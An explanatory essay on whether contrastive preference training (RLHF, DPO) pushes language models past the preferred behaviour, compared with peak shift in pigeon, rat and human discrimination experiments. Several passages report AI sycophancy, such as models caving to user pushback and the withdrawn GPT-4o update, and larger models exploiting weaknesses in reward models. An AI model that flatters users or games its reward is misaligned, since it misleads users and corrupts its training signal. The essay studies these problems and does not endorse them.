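# Whether contrastive preference training pushes models past the preferred behavior

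## How models are trained on preference pairs, and what going too far would mean

Preference training is one stage in making chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. At that point it has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering people, so developers train it further, often partly on comparisons. They take two responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model pick the better one, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the one picked and fewer like the other.

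A comparison of this kind shows which response is better, but not how far the model should move in that direction. Suppose the winners in a dataset are on average a little longer than the losers. A model trained on them might settle at the winners' length, or it might go on to write longer responses than any in the dataset. Animals in discrimination experiments respond most strongly to a stimulus beyond the one that earned them a reward, an effect known as peak shift. AI assistants have a reputation for rambling, flattery and needless caveats. It is hard to tell whether training on comparisons causes these habits, partly because "too far" can mean several things.

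### Collecting the pairs

Developers use comparisons because judging responses is easier than writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, contrasts asking annotators for perfect responses with asking them to compare several model outputs. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, adds that judging is easier than writing for AI judges too.

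A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Typically, a labeler reads both side by side and rates them on a scale, say from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers usually convert these ratings to binary labels before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label and the model gets no information about how strong the preference was.

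A preference pair also leaves out the reason for the preference. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, one response about the capital of France is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the longer one, but the pair doesn't show whether that was for the extra facts, the friendlier tone or the length. Lambert also notes that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

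Strong models, rather than people, now label much preference data, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. A method called delta learning involves no judging. A large model writes every chosen response, a much smaller model writes every rejected response, and the developer assumes that the large model's response is better.

A dataset's feature gap is the average amount of some feature in the chosen responses minus the average amount in the rejected ones. These gaps vary a lot between datasets. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, lists average response lengths for several public datasets. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, the chosen responses average 78.8 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the rejected ones 72.9, a gap of about 6. In Arena Human Preference, which holds votes from a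 public site for comparing models, the averages are 1,055 and 624, a gap of more than 430.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Getting from comparisons to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

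$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $r$ is the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to pick either. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

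The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score has no natural zero and no level that counts as "good enough". When Chang and colleagues ran an open reward model over HH-RLHF, the chosen responses averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. The minus signs mean nothing on their own, but the gap of about four points is informative.

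To train the reward model, developers minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. A pair contributes 0.69 to the loss when the two scores tie, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 0.05 when it leads by three. Anything that helps distinguish chosen from rejected responses can affect the score, including accuracy, tone, formatting and length, but the score is a single number and does not show which ones affected it.

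The language model then trains to score well, under a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this objective, $\pi$ is the model in training, and the responses $y$ are now generated by that model. The first term is their average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average, over the model's responses, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Beta sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller beta lets the model move further. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty.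 A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the developer draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its large open model, describes a very similar method for building chat data. For each prompt, NVIDIA sampled several candidates from another company's model and used a reward model to select the best.

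### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, roughly the reference model tilted toward high scores, and its formula also runs backwards. Given a trained model and its reference model, one can work out the score for which that trained model would be the best solution. This is the implicit reward:

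$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

(The full expression has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt meet.) Put the implicit reward where the reward model's score used to stand and the result is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

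The loss measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, subtracts the same measure for the rejected response, multiplies the difference by beta, and penalizes the model when the result is low. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert writes the core of this in four lines of code that subtract log-probabilities from one another.

A small example shows what the loss does and does not respond to. Take one pair, a beta of 0.1, and two possible outcomes of training:

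| | Log-probability of chosen response | Log-probability of rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Outcome A | −39 | −41 |
| Outcome B | −43 | −45 |

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. In outcome A, the chosen response's log ratio has risen by 1 and the rejected response's has fallen by 3, a difference of 4. Multiplying by beta gives 0.4, which the logistic function turns into 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. In outcome B, the chosen response's log ratio has fallen by 3 and the rejected response's has fallen by 7. The difference is again 4, so the loss is again 0.51.

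Outcome A makes the chosen response nearly three times as likely as it was, while outcome B makes it about one-twentieth as likely, yet B's loss is no worse. Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability that both responses lost in outcome B has gone to responses outside this pair. Lambert points to this as a subtle risk of the method, and researchers call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It matters here because those other responses could be anything, including exaggerated versions of the chosen one.

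### Supervised fine-tuning has a target

Compare supervised fine-tuning, the stage that normally comes before. Developers give the model a set of good responses and train it to imitate them, with nothing to contrast them against. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the responses average 80 tokens, a model that has learned them perfectly averages 80 tokens as well. A model that averages 160 pays for it, because it must be giving the actual examples too little probability. Of course real models miss the target all the time. But there is a target, and going past it costs as surely as falling short.

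The DPO loss has nothing comparable. As long as labelers agree about a pair, a wider margin always lowers the loss. The push toward a wider margin weakens as the margin grows, but it never changes sign. Its strength is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the quantity inside the logistic function. This factor is 0.5 before training, 0.40 in the example above, and below 0.01 once $m$ reaches 5. Beta restrains the model by tying it to the reference model, but no term ties it to the chosen responses.

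None of this proves that a model will overshoot in practice. Labelers disagree, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and features come bundled together. It does mean that imitation and contrast can teach different things from the same data, and there is direct evidence that they do. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked at how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. DPO raised that rate considerably. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the same dataset produced less than half of the increase. So the contrast with the rejected responses did much of the work. (Whether the DPO model also went past the model that wrote the chosen responses is a separate question, and the comparison with fine-tuning can't answer it.)

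### Too far past what?

People who worry that preference training goes too far may be measuring from different places.

People who say a model went too far may mean that it went past the chosen responses. In this sense, *overshoot* means that the trained model shows more of a feature than the chosen responses do, in the direction away from the rejected ones. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report a clear example in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They found that the chosen responses in HH-RLHF average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, while a model trained on them with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long. Counting tokens is enough to detect this overshoot, without judging how long an answer should be.

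People who say a model has gone too far may instead be comparing it with what labelers would want if asked. Someone can click on the flattering answer and still say, on reflection, that they would rather not have an assistant that flatters them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and says the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback. If the chosen responses already flatter more than people want, a model that imitates them faithfully will also flatter too much, without overshooting them.

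Or they may be comparing how often a model shows a feature with how often labelers favor it. Suppose labelers prefer bullets to prose 60% of the time. A model that uses bullets in 95% of its answers far exceeds that rate, and will often use them where labelers would have preferred prose. Matching the rate is not always right either. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

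These measures can give different results for accuracy. Suppose the chosen responses are right 70% of the time and the rejected ones 50%. When exactly one response in a pair is right, labelers pick it 80% of the time, because they sometimes miss errors. If the trained model is right 85% of the time, it overshoots the chosen responses by 15 points and also exceeds the labelers' rate. It does not exceed what anybody wants, since everyone would prefer 100%.

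Overshoot of this sort is harmless, and some developers would welcome it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took responses that no longer taught the model anything through imitation, paired them with worse ones, and reported "capability gains beyond what SFT alone can provide". The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses the same idea, but a first DPO run made the model less accurate, and the team had to turn off some load-balancing mechanisms to fix this. A gain over imitation counts as overshoot only if the model also beats the one that wrote the chosen responses.

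More accuracy is always better, so overshooting does no harm. People want other features only up to a point, and a model that goes past that point does harm. Verbosity is writing more than the request calls for. Sycophancy, as Lambert defines it, is flattering a user or agreeing too much with their stated beliefs, even when this makes the response less truthful. Hedging is adding caveats, disclaimers and expressions of doubt, and it becomes a fault when they exceed the actual uncertainty or make the answer hard to find.

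### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Much recent training effort has gone into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program decides the reward by checking a final answer or running tests on code. Developers often leave preferences out of this work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes preference tuning as good at shaping taste and poor at shaping correctness, and says that reasoning and agent projects often skip it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says preferences were left out because every prompt in the training set had a programmatic check, so a reward model would only have added noise.

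Nobody has a program that can check whether a conversation is good, so preference data is still used to train models for conversation. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a reward model on human preference data, used it throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, and then ran a separate RLHF stage near the end. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company put a specialized chat model through several rounds of RLHF and had the main model learn from it. The Ultra team observed that larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller than they are. NVIDIA uses generative reward models, a newer kind that writes out its reasoning before giving scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which this kind generalizes better than Bradley-Terry reward models. The Ultra team found that generative reward models reduce the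 exploitation but don't eliminate it.

The leading closed labs disclose less. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers but doesn't say how much the results affect training. Lambert now thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

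Because models go through several training stages in sequence, it is hard to tell which stage caused a problem. Blank and colleagues traced an Olmo 3 model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Its tendency to cave in to users more than doubled at the DPO stage and then stayed about level, so the later reinforcement learning did not remove it. By contrast, Chang and colleagues at Amazon found that their model's responses had grown longer, without becoming correspondingly more useful, before it reached RLHF. This happened during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on task outcomes. They put RLHF last in their eight-stage recipe because a learned reward is the easiest to game, and they wanted to expose the model to it only briefly. They used that stage, with an explicit penalty on length, partly to make the answers shorter again.

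## Peak shift in experiments on pigeons and people

In the 1950s, pigeons trained to peck at one color and not at another preferred a color they had never seen in training. In a typical experiment, a hungry pigeon faces a small disk that lights up in one color at a time. Pecking sometimes earns grain when the disk shows one color (the rewarded stimulus, or S+) but never when it shows the other (the unrewarded stimulus, or S−). After training, the experimenter shows the bird a range of colors, without rewards, and counts its pecks at each. A plot of those counts is called a generalization gradient.

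Training with S+ alone produces a hump centered on S+. Guttman and Kalish found this for colored lights in 1956, as recounted in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* (Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 2018). *Spatial peak shift and generalization in pigeons* (Cheng, Spetch and Johnston) found the same for the position of a square on a screen, with a gradient close to a bell curve. Adding an S− on the same dimension can produce peak shift, in which the top of the hump moves past S+, away from S−.

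### Hanson's pigeons

Harley Hanson first reported the effect in 1957 and published the full experiment in 1959. All the birds earned grain for pecking at a light of 550 nanometers, a yellowish green. A control group saw only that light in training. Four other groups also saw an S− of 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers, depending on the group.

The control group pecked most at 550 nm, the wavelength of S+. The birds whose S− was 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm, on the opposite side of S+ from S−, according to Livesey and McLaren (2009) in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*. Responding dropped sharply at 530 nm and below. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist compare the four groups and find that the closer S− was to S+, the further the peak moved from S+.

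Other experiments found the same pattern. Stevenson (1966) trained 24 pigeons with S+ at 550 and S− at 574, and those tested around S+ pecked most at 538 and 544. Weinberg (1973) gave rats a rewarded click rate of 14 per second and an unrewarded rate of 18, 36 or 72, and again the nearest S− produced the largest shift. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* found a slight effect in bumblebees, which responded about equally to S+ and to the stimulus just beyond it.

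The birds' preference for 540 over 530 is evidence against the explanation that they had learned a relation, something like "the greener, the better", since a pigeon following that rule should like 530 at least as much. Earlier experimenters had proposed this kind of explanation after finding that an animal rewarded for choosing the larger of two shapes will often pass it over for one that is larger still. Some concluded that the animal had learned "larger" rather than a particular size. Livesey and McLaren credit Nicholas Mackintosh with drawing attention to the problem with relational explanations. The extreme stimuli are the easiest to classify by the relation, yet many laboratory animals show little or no preference for them.

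### Spence's subtraction

Kenneth Spence had worked out in 1937 how an animal could respond more to a stimulus beyond S+ than to S+ itself without learning any relation between the stimuli. On his account, reward builds a tendency to respond, strongest at S+, and non-reward builds a tendency not to respond, strongest at S−. Both tendencies spread to similar stimuli, and the animal's response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second.

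Suppose that both gradients are bell curves with a width (standard deviation) of 1. S+ is at 0, S− is at −1, and inhibition is half as strong as excitation. The response at point $x$ is then

$$r(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

| Position | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (S−) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (S+) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
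| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response peaks at about 0.29. Excitation is highest at S+, so a small step from there, away from S−, barely reduces excitation but noticeably reduces inhibition, and the response rises. Further out, little inhibition remains and excitation falls quickly, so the response falls too. At 0.6 it is back to its level at S+, and at 2 the animal hardly responds.

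At its peak, the response is about 6% stronger than at S+. If excitation and inhibition have equal widths and inhibition is no stronger than excitation, the peak stays less than one width from S+, wherever S− is.

The shift also depends on the distance to S−, though less simply than Hanson's results might suggest. With S− at −2, the two gradients barely overlap and the peak is at 0.11. Moving S− to −1 brings the peak to 0.29, but moving it to −0.5 brings the peak only to about 0.305. If S− comes closer still, the shift shrinks, because subtracting one curve from another with nearly the same center barely moves the peak. For the shift to keep growing, inhibition has to get stronger as S− gets closer. This is reasonable to expect, because more of the tendency to respond generalizes to an S− close to S+, and suppressing it takes more inhibition. With inhibition at 0.8 and S− at −0.5, the peak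 is at 0.57.

The same subtraction puts the *lowest* point of the gradient beyond S−, at about −1.9 in the example. This is hard to see because a bird that has stopped pecking can't peck any less. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe how Guttman avoided this problem in 1965. He first rewarded six pigeons for pecking at 19 colors between 510 and 600 nanometers, to raise responding across that range, and then trained the birds to tell 550 from 560. Their lowest responding was then beyond S−, as the subtraction predicts.

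A 1963 experiment by Honig and colleagues, described in Collins's 1970s dissertation *Generalization and decision theory*, provides separate evidence that inhibition spreads. S+ was a plain white disk, and S− was the same disk with a black line on it. Because S+ had no line, any gradient along the line's tilt had to come from S−. Responding was lowest at the trained tilt and rose on both sides of it.

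Subtraction predicts the exact shape of the gradient less well. Collins notes that the largest depression sometimes appears at S+ rather than at S−. Adding gradients also fails when two colors are rewarded. In experiments that Ghirlanda and Enquist review, pigeons rewarded at two wavelengths 10 nanometers apart produced a single peak between them, but it was only slightly higher than responding at the rewarded colors. If the tendencies added up, the peak should have been much higher. Spence also had to assume the shapes of the gradients, and his theory doesn't explain where they come from.

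### Learning from errors

Later theorists kept the idea of opposed tendencies but applied it to the elements that represent a stimulus. Donald Blough's 1975 model is the best known. In it, a color activates many elements, some strongly and others weakly, and similar colors activate many of the same ones. Each element has a weight, and the response is the sum of the weights of the active elements. After every trial, each active element's weight changes in proportion to the error, the difference between the outcome and what the animal expected.

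Elements that S+ and S− share gain weight on rewarded trials and lose it on unrewarded ones. Elements on the side of S+ away from S− gain almost as much weight when S+ appears and lose much less when S− appears. A color slightly past S+ in that direction activates these elements more strongly, so it can draw a stronger response than S+ does.

In a simplified version of this model, all the weights start at zero, the overlap between two colors follows a bell curve of width 1, and training continues until the response is exactly 1 at S+ and 0 at S−. The result is one bell curve minus another, as in Spence's theory, but training sets the strength of the inhibition, so it doesn't have to be chosen. As a fraction of the excitation, the inhibition equals the overlap between S+ and S−, which is 0.14 when they are two widths apart, 0.61 at one width and 0.88 at half a width.

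| Position of S− | Peak with inhibition fixed at one half | Peak after error correction |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.114 | 0.035 |
| −1 | 0.293 | 0.350 |
| −0.5 | 0.305 | 0.646 |

Here the shift grows as S− gets closer to S+, as Hanson and Weinberg found, but it always stays below one width. When S− is half a width from S+, the response at the peak is about 60% higher than the response to S+.

Ghirlanda and Enquist object that nobody knows what Blough's elements correspond to in an animal. They replace the elements with receptor cells in the eye or ear, whose activity physiologists can measure. An animal in their model responds according to how much a stimulus overlaps with S+ minus how much it overlaps with S−. For colors, the model again produces a shift that grows as S− gets closer to S+, but it gives a different result for loudness and brightness.

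### When responding keeps rising

Changing the wavelength of a light while keeping its intensity the same reduces activity in some receptors and increases it in others. If the wavelength is far enough from S+, the receptors that responded to S+ stop responding. Making a sound louder, by contrast, adds activity to the same receptors, so a louder version of S+ activates everything that S+ activated, but more strongly.

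Ghirlanda and Enquist put this in terms of a straight line. Write $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the patterns of receptor activity that the two training stimuli produce. The patterns on the line through them are

$$s(x) = x\,s_+ + (1-x)\,s_-$$

so that $x=0$ is S−, $x=1$ is S+, and anything above 1 is past S+. The overlap with S+ minus the overlap with S− then works out to

$$d(x) = \lVert s_+ - s_- \rVert^2\, x + \text{constant}$$

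The squared length is always positive, so the response has no peak and increases with $x$ until the receptors cannot become any more or less active. The response does peak across wavelengths, because a series of wavelengths traces a curve through the space of receptor activity, and that curve eventually bends away from S+.

Experiments on intensity mostly agree. In a 1975 study by Huff and colleagues, rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels and not at 87, or the other way around. In both groups, responding rose from S− toward S+ and kept rising past it. The rats trained to respond to the quieter noise responded more to even quieter noise, so loudness alone does not explain the result. Some experiments do find a decline at the extremes, which the authors attribute to other things the animals have learned or inherited.

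Animals show similar preferences outside the laboratory. Ethologists call an exaggerated stimulus that works better than the natural one "supernormal". Herring gulls choosing between gray dummy eggs preferred the lighter of two shades, though not reliably when one of the dummies was white. Ringed plovers preferred dummies with black speckles on white to normal eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the nest background acts as S−, so an egg that contrasts more with the background is further from S−. They call this explanation provisional for the plovers because the experimenters tried no other dummies.

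*A century of generalization*, a 2003 review by Ghirlanda and Enquist, reports the two kinds of gradient in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. When stimulation only moves from some receptors to others, responding peaks near the familiar stimuli, at a level not much higher than the response to the familiar stimuli themselves. When intensity changes, the gradient often rises steadily, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one. Ghirlanda and Enquist see no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. In *Intensity generalisation*, Ghirlanda (2002) argues that intensity effects are hard to reconcile with any theory based on similarity alone. Such a theory predicts that an animal that has learned only about S+ will respond less to a louder version of it, because nothing is more similar to S+ than S+ itself.

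### What makes the shift disappear

Peak shift depends on S− lying to one side of S+ on the same dimension. Bloomfield (1967), in *A peak shift on a line-tilt continuum*, trained some pigeons to tell a vertical line from one tilted by 45 degrees and others to tell a vertical line from no line. Both groups learned their discrimination. The birds trained with the tilted line responded most to a line leaning the opposite way, while those trained with no line, which has no position on the tilt dimension, responded most to the vertical.

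*Stimulus generalization following three-stimulus discrimination training* (Hanson, 1961) studied training with an S− on each side of S+. On Spence's account, the effects of two equally strong S− at equal distances from S+ should cancel out, leaving the peak at S+. *When time matters*, a recent conditioning study with this layout, found no shift and cites an experiment on people by Ng and colleagues that also found none.

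Spence's account explains the height of the gradient less well. In the worked example, adding a second S− at +1 returns the peak to 0 but lowers it from 0.74 to 0.39, because more inhibition can only lower the curve. According to the Behaviorist Book Club's summary of a later experiment with birds, the gradient was both higher and steeper than after training with two colors. Subtracting inhibition fits the steeper slope but not the extra height. An error-correcting model accounts for the height better because it adds excitation to offset any inhibition that spreads to S+, which keeps the response there at the rewarded level.

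In the 1960s, Herbert Terrace found another way to remove the shift. He introduced S− at the start of training, dim and brief at first, and gradually made it brighter and longer. The pigeons learned the discrimination while hardly ever pecking at S−. Afterward their gradients peaked at S+, while birds that had learned in the usual way, with many unrewarded pecks, showed peak shift. Terrace concluded that unrewarded pecking makes S− unpleasant and that this causes the shift.

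This result is hard to explain with Spence's theory, because the tendency to peck at S+ should spread to a nearby S− whether or not the bird makes errors, and something has to counteract it. Later work cast doubt on whether errors themselves are what matters. Grusec reported in 1968 that electric shocks during S−, given regardless of what the bird did, had an effect equivalent to that of errors. If so, it is enough for S− to be unpleasant, and errors are one way of making it unpleasant.

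Peak shift can also disappear with more training. In another experiment, Terrace found peak shift after 15 sessions of ordinary discrimination training. After 60 sessions the peak was back at S+, although the birds still responded more on the side away from S−. The simple error-correcting model above cannot produce this return, because its peak stays shifted even after training has eliminated every error. The models therefore explain why a peak moves and roughly how far, but some other process in the animal can move it back.

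### Adaptation levels and averages

David Thomas proposed that people, at least, judge a stimulus against a running average of what they have recently seen, called the adaptation level. For example, a person who learns to respond to a line of length 4 and not to one of length 2 has an average of 3, and so learns to respond to lines that are 1 longer than average. If the experimenter then tests lengths from 1 to 11, the average rises toward 6, and the length the person responds to most rises toward 7. On this account the shift depends heavily on the range of test stimuli, whereas on Spence's it comes entirely from training.

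The two accounts can be hard to tell apart in a single experiment. Stevenson's birds trained with S+ at 550 nanometers and S− at 574, so S+ was 12 nanometers below the average of 562. If test colors centered on 550 lowered the average to 550, the birds' favorite color should have moved to 538. If they lowered it halfway, the favorite should have moved to 544. Stevenson reported both values, but a shift of this size would also be expected if inhibition spread from S−. Varying the test range while keeping training the same is a better way to separate the two accounts.

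A "stronger" response may mean more time spent pecking rather than faster pecking. Collins recorded the time between pecks and found that pigeons did not peck noticeably faster at some colors than at others. They either pecked at the pace they had learned for S+ or paused, and the gradient came mostly from how much of the time they spent pecking. At the shifted peak, they spent more time in the S+ rhythm than they did at S+ itself. Collins took this as support for decision theory, in which an animal treats a new stimulus as if it were one of the training stimuli, sometimes one and sometimes the other. On that view, behavior can be nearly all-or-nothing even when the average rates form a smooth curve.

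### People who find a rule

Averages can also hide differences between people. Most human experiments with simple stimuli do not find a peak near S+. Livesey and McLaren list studies of position, pitch, weight, brightness and line angle in which people kept improving toward the ends of the range. These people seem to have noticed how the two training stimuli differed and applied the difference as a rule, such as "brighter means left", which works best on the brightest stimulus.

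Livesey and McLaren tried to make such a rule hard to find. Thirty-two participants learned to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, with an unrelated task in between so that they couldn't easily compare the colors. After training, the participants were right only about 67% of the time. They then classified 15 colors, from greenish yellow to greenish blue, with no feedback. Accuracy was highest three steps beyond the training colors and slightly lower at the ends of the range, which looks like peak shift.

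But the peak appeared only early in the test. Later, accuracy kept rising to the ends of the range, probably because seeing all the colors showed people how the training colors differed. A second experiment supported this, since the early peak was related to people's inability to describe this difference. Jones and McLaren had seen something similar with brightness in 1999. People normally did best on the extreme stimuli, but after half as much training most could not identify the rule, and they did best on stimuli near the ones they had trained on. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) likewise describes peak shift in people as emerging when rules are hard to use.

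So far this suggests that people have the pigeon's way of generalizing and override it when they can. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond proposed that a human peak shift may not need it at all. Suppose half of a group rates stimuli by their similarity to S+, and the other half follows a rule such as "the bluer, the more likely". These invented ratings show what happens:

| | S+ | One step past S+ | Two steps past | End of range |
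|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity half | 80 | 75 | 45 | 20 |
| Rule half | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Average | 75 | 77.5 | 65 | 55 |

The average peaks one step past S+, though neither half does.

The experiments testing this idea used 11 colors from green to blue, with the middle one as S+ and the color two steps to one side as S−. In the first experiment, students guessed whether a vending machine would deliver a snack, which it did on 75% of S+ trials and never on S− trials. The average rating peaked one step past S+, but the evidence for a shift was weak. Of the 46 people who had learned the discrimination, 34 reported a directional rule and 11 reported going by similarity. That left few people whose ratings would lower the average at the far end of the color range.

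The second experiment replaced the snack with an electric shock, and the 33 people who learned it split more evenly, with 14 reporting a rule and 18 reporting similarity. This time the average rose significantly from S+ to the next color and fell significantly by the end of the range. A comparison group that had seen only S+ showed no shift. Its members also came up with rules, but in both directions.

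On Spence's account, the people who went by similarity are the ones who should show a shift. Their average ratings were highest one step past S+ in both experiments, but the rise over S+ was far from significant, and a Bayesian test moderately favored no difference. In the first experiment, only one of the 11 rated the next color higher than S+.

That is fairly good evidence that averaging produced the peak here, with some reservations. The groups were small, and the shift that Spence's account predicts can be small too. People described their rules only after the test, many by choosing from a list, so some may have been rationalizing their answers. Skin conductance, which might have picked up a less deliberate reaction, showed nothing significant either way. Ratings from people with a directional rule also did not climb steadily. They rose steeply between S− and S+ and were quite flat beyond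 S+, as if these people had split the colors into a safe side and a dangerous side.

The averaging explanation does not cover every case. Collins shows shifted peaks in data from three individual pigeons. People also behave more like pigeons when there is no obvious rule to state. Livesey and McLaren recount in *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension* that Wills and Mackintosh trained both species on patterns of abstract shapes that differed in how many shapes they shared, and both produced similar peak-shifted gradients.

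A more recent experiment strengthens the evidence that the species differ. Lee, Cahyadi and Lovibond (2024), in *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, varied how similar S− was to S+ across three groups of people. A more similar S− produced less peak shift in people, whereas it had produced more in Hanson's pigeons and Weinberg's rats. That would make sense if the human shift came partly from rules, since someone who can barely tell two stimuli apart is less likely to notice which way they differ.

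## What the mathematics of pairwise training predicts

Spence could predict where a pigeon's responding would peak because he assumed a formula for how reward and non-reward combine. In preference training, the training objective provides the formula. With one feature and a few simplifying assumptions, it gives an estimate of how far past the chosen responses a model should go, and this estimate is large at a beta of 0.1, a common setting.

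### The optimum of the training objective

RLHF maximizes the average score minus beta times the model's divergence from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, rearranges this objective in one line. For a single prompt, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

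The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one, and it does not depend on the model being trained. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the optimal model is $\pi^*$.

A response's probability under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 at a beta of 1, 7.4 at 0.5, and about 22,000 at 0.1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that as beta approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response.

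DPO has the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the labelers. Its implicit reward is beta times a log ratio, so if beta is ten times smaller, the log ratio must be ten times larger to fit the same labels.

### A mild preference for bullets

Suppose the labelers who prefer bullets to prose 60% of the time compare pairs of responses written by the reference model, which uses bullets in half of its answers. In half of the pairs, exactly one response has bullets, and the labelers pick that response 60% of the time. Bullets then appear in 55% of the chosen responses and 45% of the rejected ones.

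A 60% preference corresponds to a score advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. The formula multiplies the odds of bullets by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which gives these results:

| Beta | Share of answers with bullets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At a beta of 2 the model matches the chosen responses, and at a beta of 1 it matches the labelers' rate. At 0.1 the model produces a mildly preferred behavior nearly every time. Rare features can increase even more. If the reference model uses bullets in 5% of its answers, about 6% of the chosen responses have them, but a model trained to the optimum at a beta of 0.1 uses them about 75% of the time.

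### A feature that comes in amounts

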